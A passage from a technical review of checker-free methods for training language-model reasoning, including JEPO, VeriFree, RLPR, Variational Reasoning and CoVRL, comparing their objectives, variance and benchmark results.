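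In practice, Tang and colleagues depart from the bound in several ways. They divide the advantages by their standard deviation and clip them to between −1 and 1, because log-probabilities vary much more widely than 0/1 rewards. They put an adjustable weight on the answer part, and they subtract 10 points from responses that lack the phrase introducing the final answer.

They also add a KL penalty toward a frozen reference model, with β set to 0.001. They report that the penalty helps prevent the format from collapsing and the model from drifting when updates are noisy. As with GRPO, dividing the advantages by their standard deviation changes the effective weight of the penalty. If the standard deviation is 10 nats, a β of 0.001 acts like 0.01 on the original scale, far below the value of 1 that would make the objective an ELBO with a frozen prior.

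Unlike the LaTRO team, they varied β, using 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with the single-sample version. A larger β gave higher training accuracy for the same KL divergence from the reference model. But it also kept the model closer to the reference, so accuracy improved less in a fixed number of steps, and the penalty produced no overall gain in accuracy.

### JEPO's results on three kinds of data

On MATH, a set of checkable questions, Tang and colleagues compared JEPO with reinforcement learning that used a checker built on SymPy, an algebra program that recognises equivalent expressions. They trained Llama 3.1 models with four rationales per question. With the 8-billion-parameter model, training with the checker gave the best training accuracy, but multi-sample JEPO did about as well on test questions. They suspect that training with the checker overfitted more. With the 70-billion-parameter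 model, JEPO reached about 70% on the test set, slightly better than training with the checker, but it also moved the model somewhat further from the reference model.

The second dataset has about 22,000 mathematics problems from the Numina collection. The checker can't handle at least 40% of them, such as one whose reference answer is the statement that x² + (a − 1)x + 1 ≥ 0 for every real x. On this dataset, the team also tried a hybrid that trains on the checker's reward if any sampled answer passes and on JEPO's if none does.

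Ordinary reinforcement learning improved slightly faster than JEPO when only the checker graded the answers. When a 70-billion-parameter model also judged the answers that the checker had rejected, JEPO and the hybrid finished slightly ahead, particularly on the uncheckable questions. Their advantage is small partly because ordinary reinforcement learning also improved on those questions, even though the checker could give it no useful reward for them.

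The third dataset contains about 58,000 proofs. At both model sizes, JEPO gave held-out reference proofs a higher probability than supervised fine-tuning did after the same number of passes through the data, although each JEPO pass takes more compute because the model writes four rationales per proof. Much of the gain depended on the answer part of the gradient, and removing it made the model clearly worse. On MATH, by contrast, a weight of 0.01 or less on this part worked best, because a larger weight led the model to memorise answers. Tang and colleagues suggest that a rationale for a calculation usually ends with the result, while a rationale for a proof is only an outline, so the model must still learn to write the proof.

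The experiment did not include grading the proofs that the models wrote, so it shows that JEPO predicts reference proofs better than fine-tuning does, but not that it writes better proofs.

### VeriFree: the probability itself

Zhou and colleagues drop the logarithm in their method, VeriFree. If only one wording of the answer is correct, the chance that a sampled answer passes an exact-match check is the probability of that wording:

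E_z E_ŷ[ 1(ŷ = y) ] = E_z[ π_θ(y|x,z) ]

VeriFree therefore has the same objective as reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward, but never samples an answer. Its gradient is

E_z[ π_θ(y|x,z) · ( ∇ log π_θ(z|x) + ∇ log π_θ(y|x,z) ) ]

and it subtracts a leave-one-out baseline from the reward in the rationale part.

The estimate is also less noisy. After rationale A, the model gives the right answer 10% of the time, so a checker's reward would be 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.09. VeriFree gives A a reward of 0.1 every time, though which rationale the model writes is still random. Tang and colleagues prove the same reduction in variance for a version with leave-one-out baselines in both estimates.

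Replacing the model's answer with the reference answer may change how the tokenizer groups characters where the rationale meets the answer, so the model would train on a token sequence it never produced. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by ending the rationale just before the last character of the tag that opens the answer, where no token in common vocabularies crosses the boundary. Splitting after the whole tag made training unstable.

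They trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. They used no KL penalty, citing studies in which removing it had made little difference, so they did not need to keep a reference model in memory. They mainly compared their method with reinforcement learning that used a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the checker. Both benchmarks in the table are multiple-choice tests across many subjects.

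| Accuracy in % | Before training | Model as checker | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, 4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| SuperGPQA, 1.7B | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| SuperGPQA, 4B | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| SuperGPQA, 8B | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

Most of the differences between the two methods are below one point, and the comparison runs also had deductions for bad formatting and answers of the wrong length. VeriFree's clearer advantage is that it gets these results without a second model. Its training also transfers across subjects, since a model trained without any mathematics questions still improved on mathematics benchmarks.

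### How the logarithm changes what the model learns

As with LaTRO, the logarithm gives a useful signal on questions the model almost never gets right. If a better rationale raises the probability of the reference answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, the log-probability reward rises by 6.9 but the probability reward by only 0.001. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses a log-probability reward, because a checker's score of 0 or 1 gives sparse feedback.

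The difference is decisive for long answers. If each token of a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 10^−60, so a probability reward is practically zero for every rationale.

Using the log-probability as the reward also encourages caution. Suppose one model's rationales give the right answer a probability of 1 half the time and 0.001 otherwise, while another model's rationales always give it a probability of 0.3. The first model has the higher average probability (0.5 versus 0.3), but the second gets the higher log-probability reward (an average of −1.20 versus −3.45).

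Kwiatkowski and colleagues observed this trade-off when they trained the same models with different rewards. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, with 32 rationales per question and a KL coefficient of 0.001. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about each token of the reference answer, and the best possible value is 1.

| Reward | Greedy accuracy, % | Accuracy at temperature 1, % | Perplexity |
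|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.9 |
| Checker, 0 or 1 | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.3 |
| Probability | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.9 |
| Mean token probability | 57.4 | 47.3 | 2.0 |
| Log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.6 |

Greedy accuracy is nearly the same for every reward. At temperature 1, the model trained on log-probability scores 11 points lower than the one trained with a checker, because it assigns some probability to other plausible answers.

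This qualifies Zhou and colleagues' explanation that the weaker results reported for JEPO and LaTRO come from optimising a subtly different objective. The objective does differ, but how much this lowers performance depends on how the answers are sampled. Tang and colleagues tested their models at temperature 1, the setting least favourable to a log-probability reward.

JEPO's multi-sample bound recovers part of the loss. In four comparisons by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, each with four rationales per question, JEPO scored 3.5 to 6.2 points higher in accuracy at temperature 1 than the plain log-probability reward. With greedy decoding the differences were smaller, and in one comparison JEPO was less accurate. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that JEPO's extra complexity isn't worthwhile in their setting, which is reasonable for greedy decoding but less so for sampling.

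### Answers with many correct wordings

VeriFree's equivalence with a checker assumes a single correct wording, but 8/5 is also 1.6. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* compares two ways to estimate p, the probability that the model answers correctly after a given rationale, when N wordings count as correct. The likelihood-based estimate picks one of the N wordings at random, computes its probability and multiplies by N. The accuracy-based estimate samples an answer from the model and checks it. Both are right on average, and their worst-case variances are

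likelihood: (N − 1) · p²  accuracy: p · (1 − p)

When the correct answer has only one wording, as in VeriFree's case, the likelihood estimate has zero variance. With ten wordings and p = 0.5, its variance is highest when the model puts the entire 0.5 on one wording. The estimate is then 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 2.25, compared with 0.25 for sampling and checking. If the model spreads the 0.5 evenly across the ten wordings, the likelihood estimate is exact.

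Sampling has the lower worst-case variance whenever p is at least 1/N, but the likelihood can do better on hard questions. At p = 0.05 with ten wordings, the likelihood's worst-case variance is 0.0225, compared with 0.0475 for sampling.

The problem is worse than the theorem implies for JEPO and VeriFree, which use one fixed wording of the answer and never draw from the full set. This biases the reward, and the error does not average out. If the reference is 8/5 and the model usually writes 1.6, sound reasoning gets almost no reward. Adding up the probabilities of all equivalent answers would fix this, but Tang and colleagues note that listing them takes a lot of work when it is possible at all.

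To test a partial remedy, Zhou and colleagues collected additional correct wordings of the answers to MATH questions from a stronger model's checked responses, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without them. The extra wordings improved results on four mathematics benchmarks only slightly. The effect could be larger for free-form text, because short mathematical answers have few common forms.

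*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* also compares the estimates in training, using them to weight rationales for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4% with the accuracy-based estimate and 43.0% with the plain likelihood. This agrees with the theorem, but the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which removes the effect of length from the likelihood, also reached 45.4%. The plain likelihood therefore probably did worse more because of answer length than because of alternative wordings.

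### RLPR: a steadier reward

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) made three changes to stabilise the reward. The most important was to replace the product of the reference answer's token probabilities with their mean. For example, a three-token answer might have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, with the first low because the model prefers a synonym. If another rationale raises the first to 0.05, the product becomes five times larger, while the mean only rises from 0.537 to 0.550.

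They also subtract the score that the reference answer gets without any rationale, and set negative results to zero. If training compares responses to the same question, as GRPO does, subtracting the same number from all their scores has no effect by itself. The benefit must come from the cut-off at zero, which gives the same reward to every rationale that scores worse than no rationale. Finally, they skip questions whose rewards vary little between responses, using a threshold that follows the average variation during training.

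| Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy in % | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Without subtracting the no-rationale score | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Without skipping questions | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Whole-answer likelihood as the reward | 33.5 | 34.2 |

With the whole-answer likelihood, the model ended up worse than before training. VeriFree avoids this by leaving out long answers, but RLPR's 77,000 training questions had no limit on answer length. Across seven benchmarks, RLPR averaged 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for training with a rule-based checker and 49.4% for Yu and colleagues' reproduction of VeriFree. VeriFree was also more sensitive to the prompt. In a test with a smaller model and three prompt templates, its accuracy fell by 8 points with one template, while RLPR's stayed about the same.

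In a direct test of the reward, people marked eight responses to each of 100 questions. On the general questions, a rule-based checker ranked a correct response above a wrong one only 61% of the time (counting ties as half), mostly because it rejected correct answers in unfamiliar wording. A model trained as a checker scored 69%, and the mean token probability of the reference answer did better than both.

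Averaging the token probabilities makes the reward tolerant of synonyms, but equally tolerant of a wrong number. In a 20-token answer, if a rationale lowers the probability of the one decisive number from 1 to 0 and the other tokens keep their probabilities, the reward falls by only 0.05.

### Ordinary text as the reference answer

The same idea works in pretraining, because the next words in any text can serve as the reference answer. Quiet-STaR, a 2024 successor to STaR, trains a model to write short rationales throughout ordinary text and reinforces those that make the following words more probable. *RLP* (2025) rewards a rationale for raising the log-probability of the next token above its value without a rationale. Its analysis uses the same Jensen bound as JEPO and shows that the bound is tight when the next token is equally probable after every rationale, for example because the model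 ignores them. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) keeps a 0/1 reward, based on whether the model predicted the next token correctly.

### Rationales that only state the answer

A rationale that derives 33 and one that only asserts it can make the answer 33 equally probable, so none of these rewards distinguishes them. The model does not see the reference answer while it writes, which limits the problem to answers it can guess or has memorised over repeated passes through the data. A KL penalty of the usual size would not help much, because at β = 0.001 the model loses only 0.005 points of reward by always writing an assertion that the base model writes 1% of the time.

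On mathematics, this training doesn't seem to make models switch to bare assertions. The Qwen model that Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained on log-probability wrote rationales of 381 tokens on average, up from 222 before training. Zhou and colleagues also saw responses get longer, though length doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound.

### Long answers and disappearing rationales

The probability of a long answer depends heavily on style. In a 300-token proof, a rationale that sets the right tone and raises each token's log-probability by 0.02 nats adds 6 nats to the proof's log-probability. A rationale that supplies the key idea but raises only one token's probability, from 0.05 to 1, adds about 3 nats.

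Tang and colleagues report two results consistent with this. In the proof experiment, every run improved sharply at the start, which they attribute to the model learning the format. On the partly checkable Numina problems, reinforcement learning with a checker raised accuracy without making the reference answers more probable.

More seriously, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that rationales collapsed when the answers were long. On proofs, the rationales of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and its perplexity was 3.04, the same as after fine-tuning without rationales. Rewarding the mean token probability, as RLPR does, led to the same collapse. The plain probability reward kept the rationales long, but only because the model learned almost nothing.

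They found that, before training, longer rationales tended to come with a lower log-probability of the answer. The untrained model predicted a proof better directly after the question than after its own rationale. Fine-tuning the model first to write answers after rationales kept the rationales at 100 to 200 tokens, but the final perplexity only matched that of fine-tuning without rationales. JEPO beat fine-tuning in the proof experiment by Tang's team, which trained for about ten times as long and with larger batches. Long rationales may therefore help only with much more computation.

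The logarithm itself may contribute. Suppose a theorem has two equally natural proofs and the reference uses one of them. Without a rationale, the model gives the reference half the probability it would have after a rationale that chose the right proof, a loss of 0.69 nats. A rationale that chooses one proof is wrong half the time. If a wrong choice lowers the reference's log-probability by 30 nats, the average loss is 15 nats, so the reward favours rationales that don't choose a proof.

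Under a probability reward, committing does not lower the average reward, because the reference has an average probability of one half either way. This would explain why rationales on short-answer mathematics questions shortened early in training with log-probability rewards but not with probability rewards. Kwiatkowski and colleagues could not fully account for that difference and did not test this explanation. It also implies that the multi-sample bound should help, since with four rationales the average loss falls to about 2.6 nats. On the Llama proofs, JEPO's rationales stayed longer than those from the plain log-probability reward, but at 34 tokens they were still far too short to outline a proof.

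## Variational Reasoning and CoVRL: rationales written with the answer in view

JEPO, VeriFree and RLPR can score a rationale without a checker, but the model still has to find a useful rationale by itself, and on hard questions it almost never does. A guide, which sees the right answer before it writes, succeeds more often. In *RAVR*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took 50 hard questions that the small model Qwen3-1.7B had failed eight times each, and asked the same model to derive the reasoning with the answers in the prompt. A GPT-5 judge found the reasoning coherent for more than half of them.

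They also prove that rationales from the posterior are better on average than rationales from the prior. Let s(z) be the probability of the right answer after rationale z, and let μ be its average under the prior. The average under the posterior is μ + Var(s)/μ. In the toy case with rationales A, B and C, that is 0.32 + 0.115/0.32, or 0.68.

The proof applies to the posterior defined by Bayes' rule. A model with the answer in its prompt samples from a different distribution, which may include text the model would almost never write without the answer. Variational Reasoning and CoVRL (coupled variational reinforcement learning) both use a guide that is given the answer, and rely on a KL term to address this difference between distributions.

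### The gap between the guide and the unaided model

With a guide q, the KL term of the ELBO becomes KL( q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|x) ), where p(z|x) is the model's distribution over rationales given only the question. This term is large when the guide relies on the answer. Suppose the guide states the answer in its first sentence 90% of the time, and the unaided model does so once in 10,000 attempts. This difference alone adds 8.0 nats. A perfect guide would have a total divergence of only 4.6 nats on a question the model solves 1% of the time.

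Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured the damage when nothing limits the gap. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 math problems twice, once from the problem alone and once with the answer in the prompt and a request for reasoning that reaches it. They kept only the correct solutions and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on unaided solutions scored 95.1% on MATH-500, about the same as before training, while the other copy scored 78.9%. On olympiad-level AIME problems, the two copies scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively.

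Filtering by the final answer can't catch this, because every solution in both sets is correct. The visible sign was that 47% of the answer-guided rationales stated the answer within their first fifth, compared with 27% of the unaided ones. Lee and colleagues trained a model on only these early-answer rationales, and it scored 64.2%. Deleting the line that first stated the answer raised the score to 88.8%. Seeing the answer did much less harm than being told to work toward it. Accuracy after training was 90.7% when the prompt showed the answer but asked the model to derive it first.

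By the rejection-sampling argument, correct solutions written without seeing the answer are samples from the posterior. The experiment therefore compares posterior samples with the output of an untrained guide, and the guide's rationales were much worse training data.

The size of the KL gap is only a rough measure of a guide's quality. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compared a teacher's token predictions with a student's, with and without the solution in the teacher's prompt. Adding the solution increased the forward KL divergence in all 12 settings, but larger increases did not reliably lead to larger gains from training. Useful hints, copied answers and harmless differences of style all contribute to the divergence.

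### Importance weights for long rationales

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, by nearly the same team as VeriFree, trains a separate guide and uses the multi-sample bound. For each question, the guide reads an answer hint y′ and writes K rationales. Each one gets the weight

ρ = [ π_θ(z|x) / q(z|x,y′) ] · π_θ(correct|x,z)

where π_θ is the model in training. After dividing the weights by their sum, the method fine-tunes the model on the rationales and on correct answers to follow them, in proportion to the weights. There is no separate penalty with a coefficient β. The first factor does that job, since the average of its logarithm over the guide's samples is minus the KL divergence from guide to model.

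The weights correct for an imperfect guide. If the guide matched the toy posterior, every rationale would have a weight of 0.32 (for A, 0.70/0.219 × 0.1). If it wrote C too often, C's weight would fall below 0.32.

For rationales of thousands of tokens, the ratio has the same variance problem as importance weights in off-policy training. A small difference in the average log-ratio per token, such as −0.020 versus −0.022, makes one weight 22,000 times the other over 5,000 tokens. The team therefore takes the geometric mean, raising the ratio to the power 1/L for a rationale of L tokens, which changes the two weights to 0.980 and 0.978.

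This also removes the bias toward short text that shrank rationales to nothing in the TRICE team's experiments with a guide. The researchers found that a rationale's length correlated strongly with its raw log-ratio, which confirms that the bias was present here too.

The price is that the KL gap almost disappears from the weights. With exact weights and many samples, the guide cancels out:

q · (π_θ/q) · π_θ(correct|x,z) = π_θ(z|x) · π_θ(correct|x,z)

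This is proportional to the model's own posterior, whatever the guide. With the geometric mean, and rationales of equal length L, the target is instead proportional to

q^(1−1/L) · π_θ(z|x)^(1/L) · π_θ(correct|x,z)

At 5,000 tokens, the guide's exponent is 0.9998, so the model learns to imitate the guide's successful rationales with hardly any correction for how unnatural they are. An opening that states the answer and is 9,000 times more likely under the guide than under the model would divide the exact weight by 9,000, but it lowers the normalised weight by only 0.2%.

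### Training the guide with forward KL

Because the weights correct so little, the guide itself has to write natural rationales. Maximising the ELBO would train the guide on its own samples with reverse KL. The team argues that this may make it collapse into shortcuts, such as leaking the answer into the rationale, and also mentions unexpected behaviour in pilot runs.

Variational Reasoning uses forward KL, which averages over the posterior. The model writes M rationales from the question alone, and each gets a weight equal to its accuracy, estimated from sampled answers. The guide then learns to write the same rationales when it has the hint. If the model writes rationale A twice and rationale B once, and A has an accuracy of 0.1 and B has 0.8, B gets 80% of the total weight.

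The guide thus imitates only rationales the model wrote without seeing the answer, so it has no examples of pasted answers to copy. However, forward KL needs rationales that succeed. If all M rationales for a question fail, that question contributes nothing to training, even though such questions are the ones that need a guide. The guide has to learn how to use hints by training on questions the model can already solve, and then generalize to harder ones.

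One ablation suggests that guides generalise to new questions. The team trained a guide on 15,710 questions and had it write rationales for 1,000 others. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on those rationales averaged 45.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.4% when the guide had trained on the same questions. Because the 1,000 questions were a random sample, the ablation does not test transfer from easy questions to hard ones.

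### The two stages in practice

The full algorithm alternates between two stages:

1. The current model writes rationales without the answer, and the guide trains on them by forward KL.
2. The guide writes rationales with the hint, and the model trains on them with the normalised weights.

The experiments ran for only one round. The team first fine-tuned an initial model on Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a set of 16,710 mathematics and programming questions with rationales from a stronger model, either DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B-Preview. They trained the guide on the same dataset, starting from the same base model. The guide then wrote eight rationales per question. For each rationale, the initial model sampled eight answers, and a checker marked them.

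For the main results, they kept the rationale with the highest weight for each question and mixed these rationales with the original dataset. Although small, the geometric mean matters here because it breaks ties. When several rationales led to the right answer every time, they kept the one closest to the initial model's own writing, however small the difference.

The hints could be long. In a published example, a question about equiangular parallelograms, the hint is a full solution that defines each term and rules out the wrong options. The guide therefore receives more information than the answer alone, and much of the reasoning in these experiments came from stronger models. The prior is also an already distilled model, so the experiments are a less pure case of self-generated rationales than TRICE or LaTRO.

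### Accuracy weighting in rejection sampling and GRPO

The same paper shows that two common methods also minimise a forward KL divergence, but with a different weight for each question. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model π_ref writes the attempts, and training uses the correct ones. The average gradient for the rationale is

E_ref[ π_ref(correct|x,z) · ∇ log π_θ(z|x) ]

By Bayes' rule, π_ref(z|x) times π_ref(correct|x,z) equals the accuracy P_ref times the posterior over rationales. Taking P_ref out of the average gives

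−P_ref · ∇ KL( posterior of π_ref ‖ π_θ )

This is STaR's accuracy weighting applied to a forward KL divergence. Reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward has the same gradient when π_ref is the current model, held fixed for one step. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(P(1 − P)), which changes the weight from P to √(P/(1 − P)).

Both weights rise with accuracy, so the team concludes that these methods are biased toward easy questions. The conclusion holds for hard questions, although GRPO's bias is milder. A question solved half the time counts ten times as much as one solved 1% of the time under GRPO, compared with 50 times as much under the other method.

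For easy questions, the weight alone is misleading, because the KL gradient shrinks as the model approaches its posterior. Suppose rationales are either sound and always succeed or unsound and always fail, and training adjusts only the log-odds of a sound one. The KL gradient is then 1 − P, and multiplying it by the weight gives the total push:

| Accuracy | GRPO's weight | Push, 0/1 reward | Push, GRPO | Push, log-likelihood |
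|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 3.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 9.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

GRPO gives the most weight to questions of medium difficulty. Compared with training on the log-likelihood, it gives less weight to hard questions and more to easy ones.

A reward for correct formatting makes the neglect worse. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, and anything else earns 0. On a question with 1% accuracy and 90% correct formatting, the weight on correctness is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009, and the weight on format is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, so the model learns mostly about format from such questions. Making the reward for a well-formatted wrong answer negative doesn't fix this, because only differences between rewards matter. The paper instead divides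 each part of the reward by the model's current success rate on that part.

### Results on Qwen models

The table shows accuracy in percent for two Qwen3 models without instruction tuning. Bespoke-Stratos refers to ordinary fine-tuning on the original dataset. General-Reasoner is a separately published model, trained using GRPO with a second model as the checker.

| Benchmark | 4B, before training | 4B, General-Reasoner | 4B, Bespoke-Stratos | 4B, Variational Reasoning | 8B, Bespoke-Stratos | 8B, Variational Reasoning |
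|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 45.3 | 71.7 | 84.7 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 91.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 4.8 | 19.1 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 28.9 | 32.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 27.7 | 55.0 | 70.2 | 75.6 | 78.9 | 85.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 23.4 | 45.2 | 50.5 | 55.7 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 18.5 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 86.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 5.5 | 17.9 | 19.5 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 49.3 |
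| LiveCodeBench, hard | 1.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 13.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 29.1 | 41.0 | 45.0 | 45.3 | 53.0 | 53.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.9 | 61.4 | 63.0 | 65.5 | 68.7 | 70.8 |

Bespoke-Stratos is the fairer baseline because it uses the same questions and number of training steps. Variational Reasoning beats it on every benchmark, by 12 to 14 points on medium programming problems but by less than one point on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The comparison with General-Reasoner mostly reflects different training data. Evaluation settings also matter, since General-Reasoner's developers reported 80.6% on MATH-500 for the same model.

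Variational Reasoning also compares its method with Reinforcement Learning Teachers (RLT) on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. RLT trains a guide by policy gradient, rewarding explanations that help a student model reach the solution and are natural for it to produce. The paper shows that this closely resembles training the guide by reverse KL. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Variational Reasoning averaged 47.9% to 49.0% in mathematics, depending on the prompt and the weights, against 47.6% for RLT. With 32 billion parameters, it scored 71.2% or 72.0% against 70.4%. These leads are small, and the two methods differ in more than the direction of the KL, so this comparison supports forward KL less strongly than the argument for it does.

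The answer hint helped. When the 4-billion-parameter model's added rationales came from the initial model without a hint, its mathematics average fell from 55.7% to 48.2%, below the 51.4% of Bespoke-Stratos, which had no added rationales.

This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that unaided rationales were far better. Two differences probably explain it. Their guide was untrained, whereas this one had learned from rationales written without the answer. Their model could also solve 95% of the test problems already, so hints could not help much.

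The guide's prompt does not itself protect against copying. One of the two templates asks the guide to reverse-engineer the steps that lead to the given solution, much like the harmful instruction in Lee and colleagues' experiment. In the published example, though, the guide begins as if it had never seen the question, tests all five options and checks its choice several times. This one example is encouraging, but the team doesn't report how often the guide states the answer early. They also didn't train a guide with reverse KL under otherwise identical conditions, which would show how much forward KL reduces copying.

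### CoVRL: one model under two prompts

*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model as both guide and student. With one prompt, the model receives the question and writes reasoning followed by an answer. With the other, it receives both the question and the right answer, then writes the reasoning. RAVR also uses two prompts, but instructs the guide to write a first-person monologue with no sign that it knows the answer.

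Wen and colleagues object to training only on the guide's rationales. The KL term discourages the guide from writing text that is unlikely without the answer, but it doesn't make the guide cover everything the unaided model tends to write. Some kinds of rationales that the model writes at test time would then get no training.

Their solution is a composite distribution that averages the two prompts' predictions at each token:

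p′(next token) = ½ · p(next token | question) + ½ · q(next token | question, answer)

The objective is the ELBO with p′ in place of q. Its reward is the log-probability of the reference answer, and its penalty is KL(p′ ‖ p). If the guide gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the unaided model gives it 0.001, the composite gives it 0.45. The composite never gives a token less than half of its unaided probability. This guarantee is weak over a whole rationale because the halves multiply, so 100 tokens could lower the rationale's probability by a factor of 2^100.

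CoVRL uses hybrid sampling, which generates each rationale entirely under one of the two prompts, chosen at random with equal odds. Sampling from the composite would require running both prompts at every token, which standard software does not support. CoVRL then multiplies each token's update by p′ divided by the token's probability under the prompt that produced it.

Another term trains the model to give the reference answer, but only after well-formatted rationales that scored above average. This avoids teaching the model to give the right answer after bad reasoning, a problem Zhou and colleagues raised with LaTRO.

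The KL term measures the guide's distance from the current model under the question-only prompt, not from a frozen base model. It can shrink because the guide becomes more natural or because the unaided model becomes more like the guide. Training has to produce the second effect, since people will use the model without the answer, but this can also pass on bad habits. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) analyses a similar objective for models that reason in continuous vectors instead of text. It finds that matching in one direction can contaminate the prior with shifts that depend on the answer, and argues for KL terms in both directions.

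### CoVRL's results

Wen and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on non-mathematical questions with reference answers. They trained the baselines on the same questions with the same settings. They used the single-sample version of JEPO.

| Accuracy in % | Before training | LaTRO | JEPO | VeriFree | RAVR | RLPR | CoVRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 26.1 | 31.0 | 31.6 | 28.9 | 30.2 | 31.3 | 30.4 |
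| MMLU-Pro | 36.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 44.1 | 44.5 | 44.9 | 46.5 |
| TheoremQA | 25.2 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| AQuA | 55.6 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 77.3 |
| CARP-EN | 54.3 | 50.5 | 63.4 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| MATH-500 | 44.7 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 66.3 |
| Minerva | 18.6 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 24.0 | 23.3 | 24.7 | 25.5 |
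| SAT-Math | 76.5 | 90.1 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 97.1 |
| Average | 37.8 | 44.7 | 46.5 | 47.1 | 47.8 | 47.9 | 50.2 |

The paper's headline gains of 12.4% over the base model and 2.3% over RLPR, the strongest baseline, are in percentage points. CoVRL has the best score on every benchmark except GPQA. All methods used the same settings, which Wen and colleagues chose for CoVRL, so the other methods might do better with their own. RAVR, which also uses answer-guided rationales, did no better than RLPR, so answer guidance alone does not explain CoVRL's lead.

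The method also improved larger and newer models. The average rose from 40.5% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, from 47.4% to 56.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.7% to 58.1% for Qwen3-14B, all without instruction tuning. Versions already trained for reasoning gained less: 4.0 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.9 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Most of the 4.0-point gain came from GPQA and SAT-Math, while scores on Minerva and CARP-EN fell. A training step took about a fifth longer than with GRPO.

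### How the KL term holds the two prompts together

Cutting the KL coefficient to 0.1 lowered CoVRL's average from 50.2% to 27.4%, about ten points below the untrained model. Wen and colleagues saw the KL divergence grow during these runs and attribute the drop to the mismatch between training and use. LaTRO and GRPO work with much smaller coefficients, but they don't rely on the penalty to keep a guide that sees the answer close to the model people will use.

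The formula for the composite suggests why CoVRL depends heavily on the KL term. The gradient of log p′ is split between the two prompts in proportion to the probability each gives the token. If a token has a probability of 0.9 under the guide and 0.001 under the question-only prompt, the question-only prompt gets about 0.1% of the update. So the reward mostly trains the guide to write such tokens, although some of the learning may carry over because the two prompts share weights. The KL term directly trains the model to write them without seeing the answer.

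CoVRL introduces another bias by clipping each token's weight to between 0.7 and 1.3. In a rationale from the guide, the weight is ½ + p/(2q), which is below 0.7 whenever the unaided probability p is less than 40% of the guide's probability q. Under the usual clipping rule, such a token still gets an update if the rationale scored above average, but none if it scored below. The reward can therefore reinforce unnatural text from the guide, but only the KL term can discourage it. The token weights also don't correct for the text before each token, which came from one prompt rather than from the composite.

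Varying the sampling odds shows that both kinds of rationale are useful, since an even split did best. When 90% of rationales came from the question-only prompt, the model did worse than when 10% did, and its rationales became shorter. Wen and colleagues suggest that the reward was hard to improve at 90%, so the model lowered its KL penalty by writing less.

The evidence about copying is indirect. Rewards rose under both prompts during training, so the unaided model learned something that helps to predict the answers. Three language models also judged rationales for 100 MMLU-Pro questions before and after training, on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores for factual accuracy rose by 0.17 to 0.25, but scores for coherence (whether each step follows from earlier ones) rose by only 0.04 to 0.10. A model that had learned to announce answers and justify them afterwards would probably score badly on coherence,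 so these results are evidence against severe copying. They don't rule out milder copying, and the judges did not compare CoVRL with a model trained only on unaided rationales.

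## Language drift: whether the penalty keeps rationales readable

During training, a model's rationales can move away from ordinary human language, a problem called language drift. A KL penalty toward the base model might limit this drift, because the base model learned to write from human text. Theory partly supports this idea, but almost no experiments test it directly. Researchers developing these methods mostly measured accuracy, and few checked whether people could still read the rationales.

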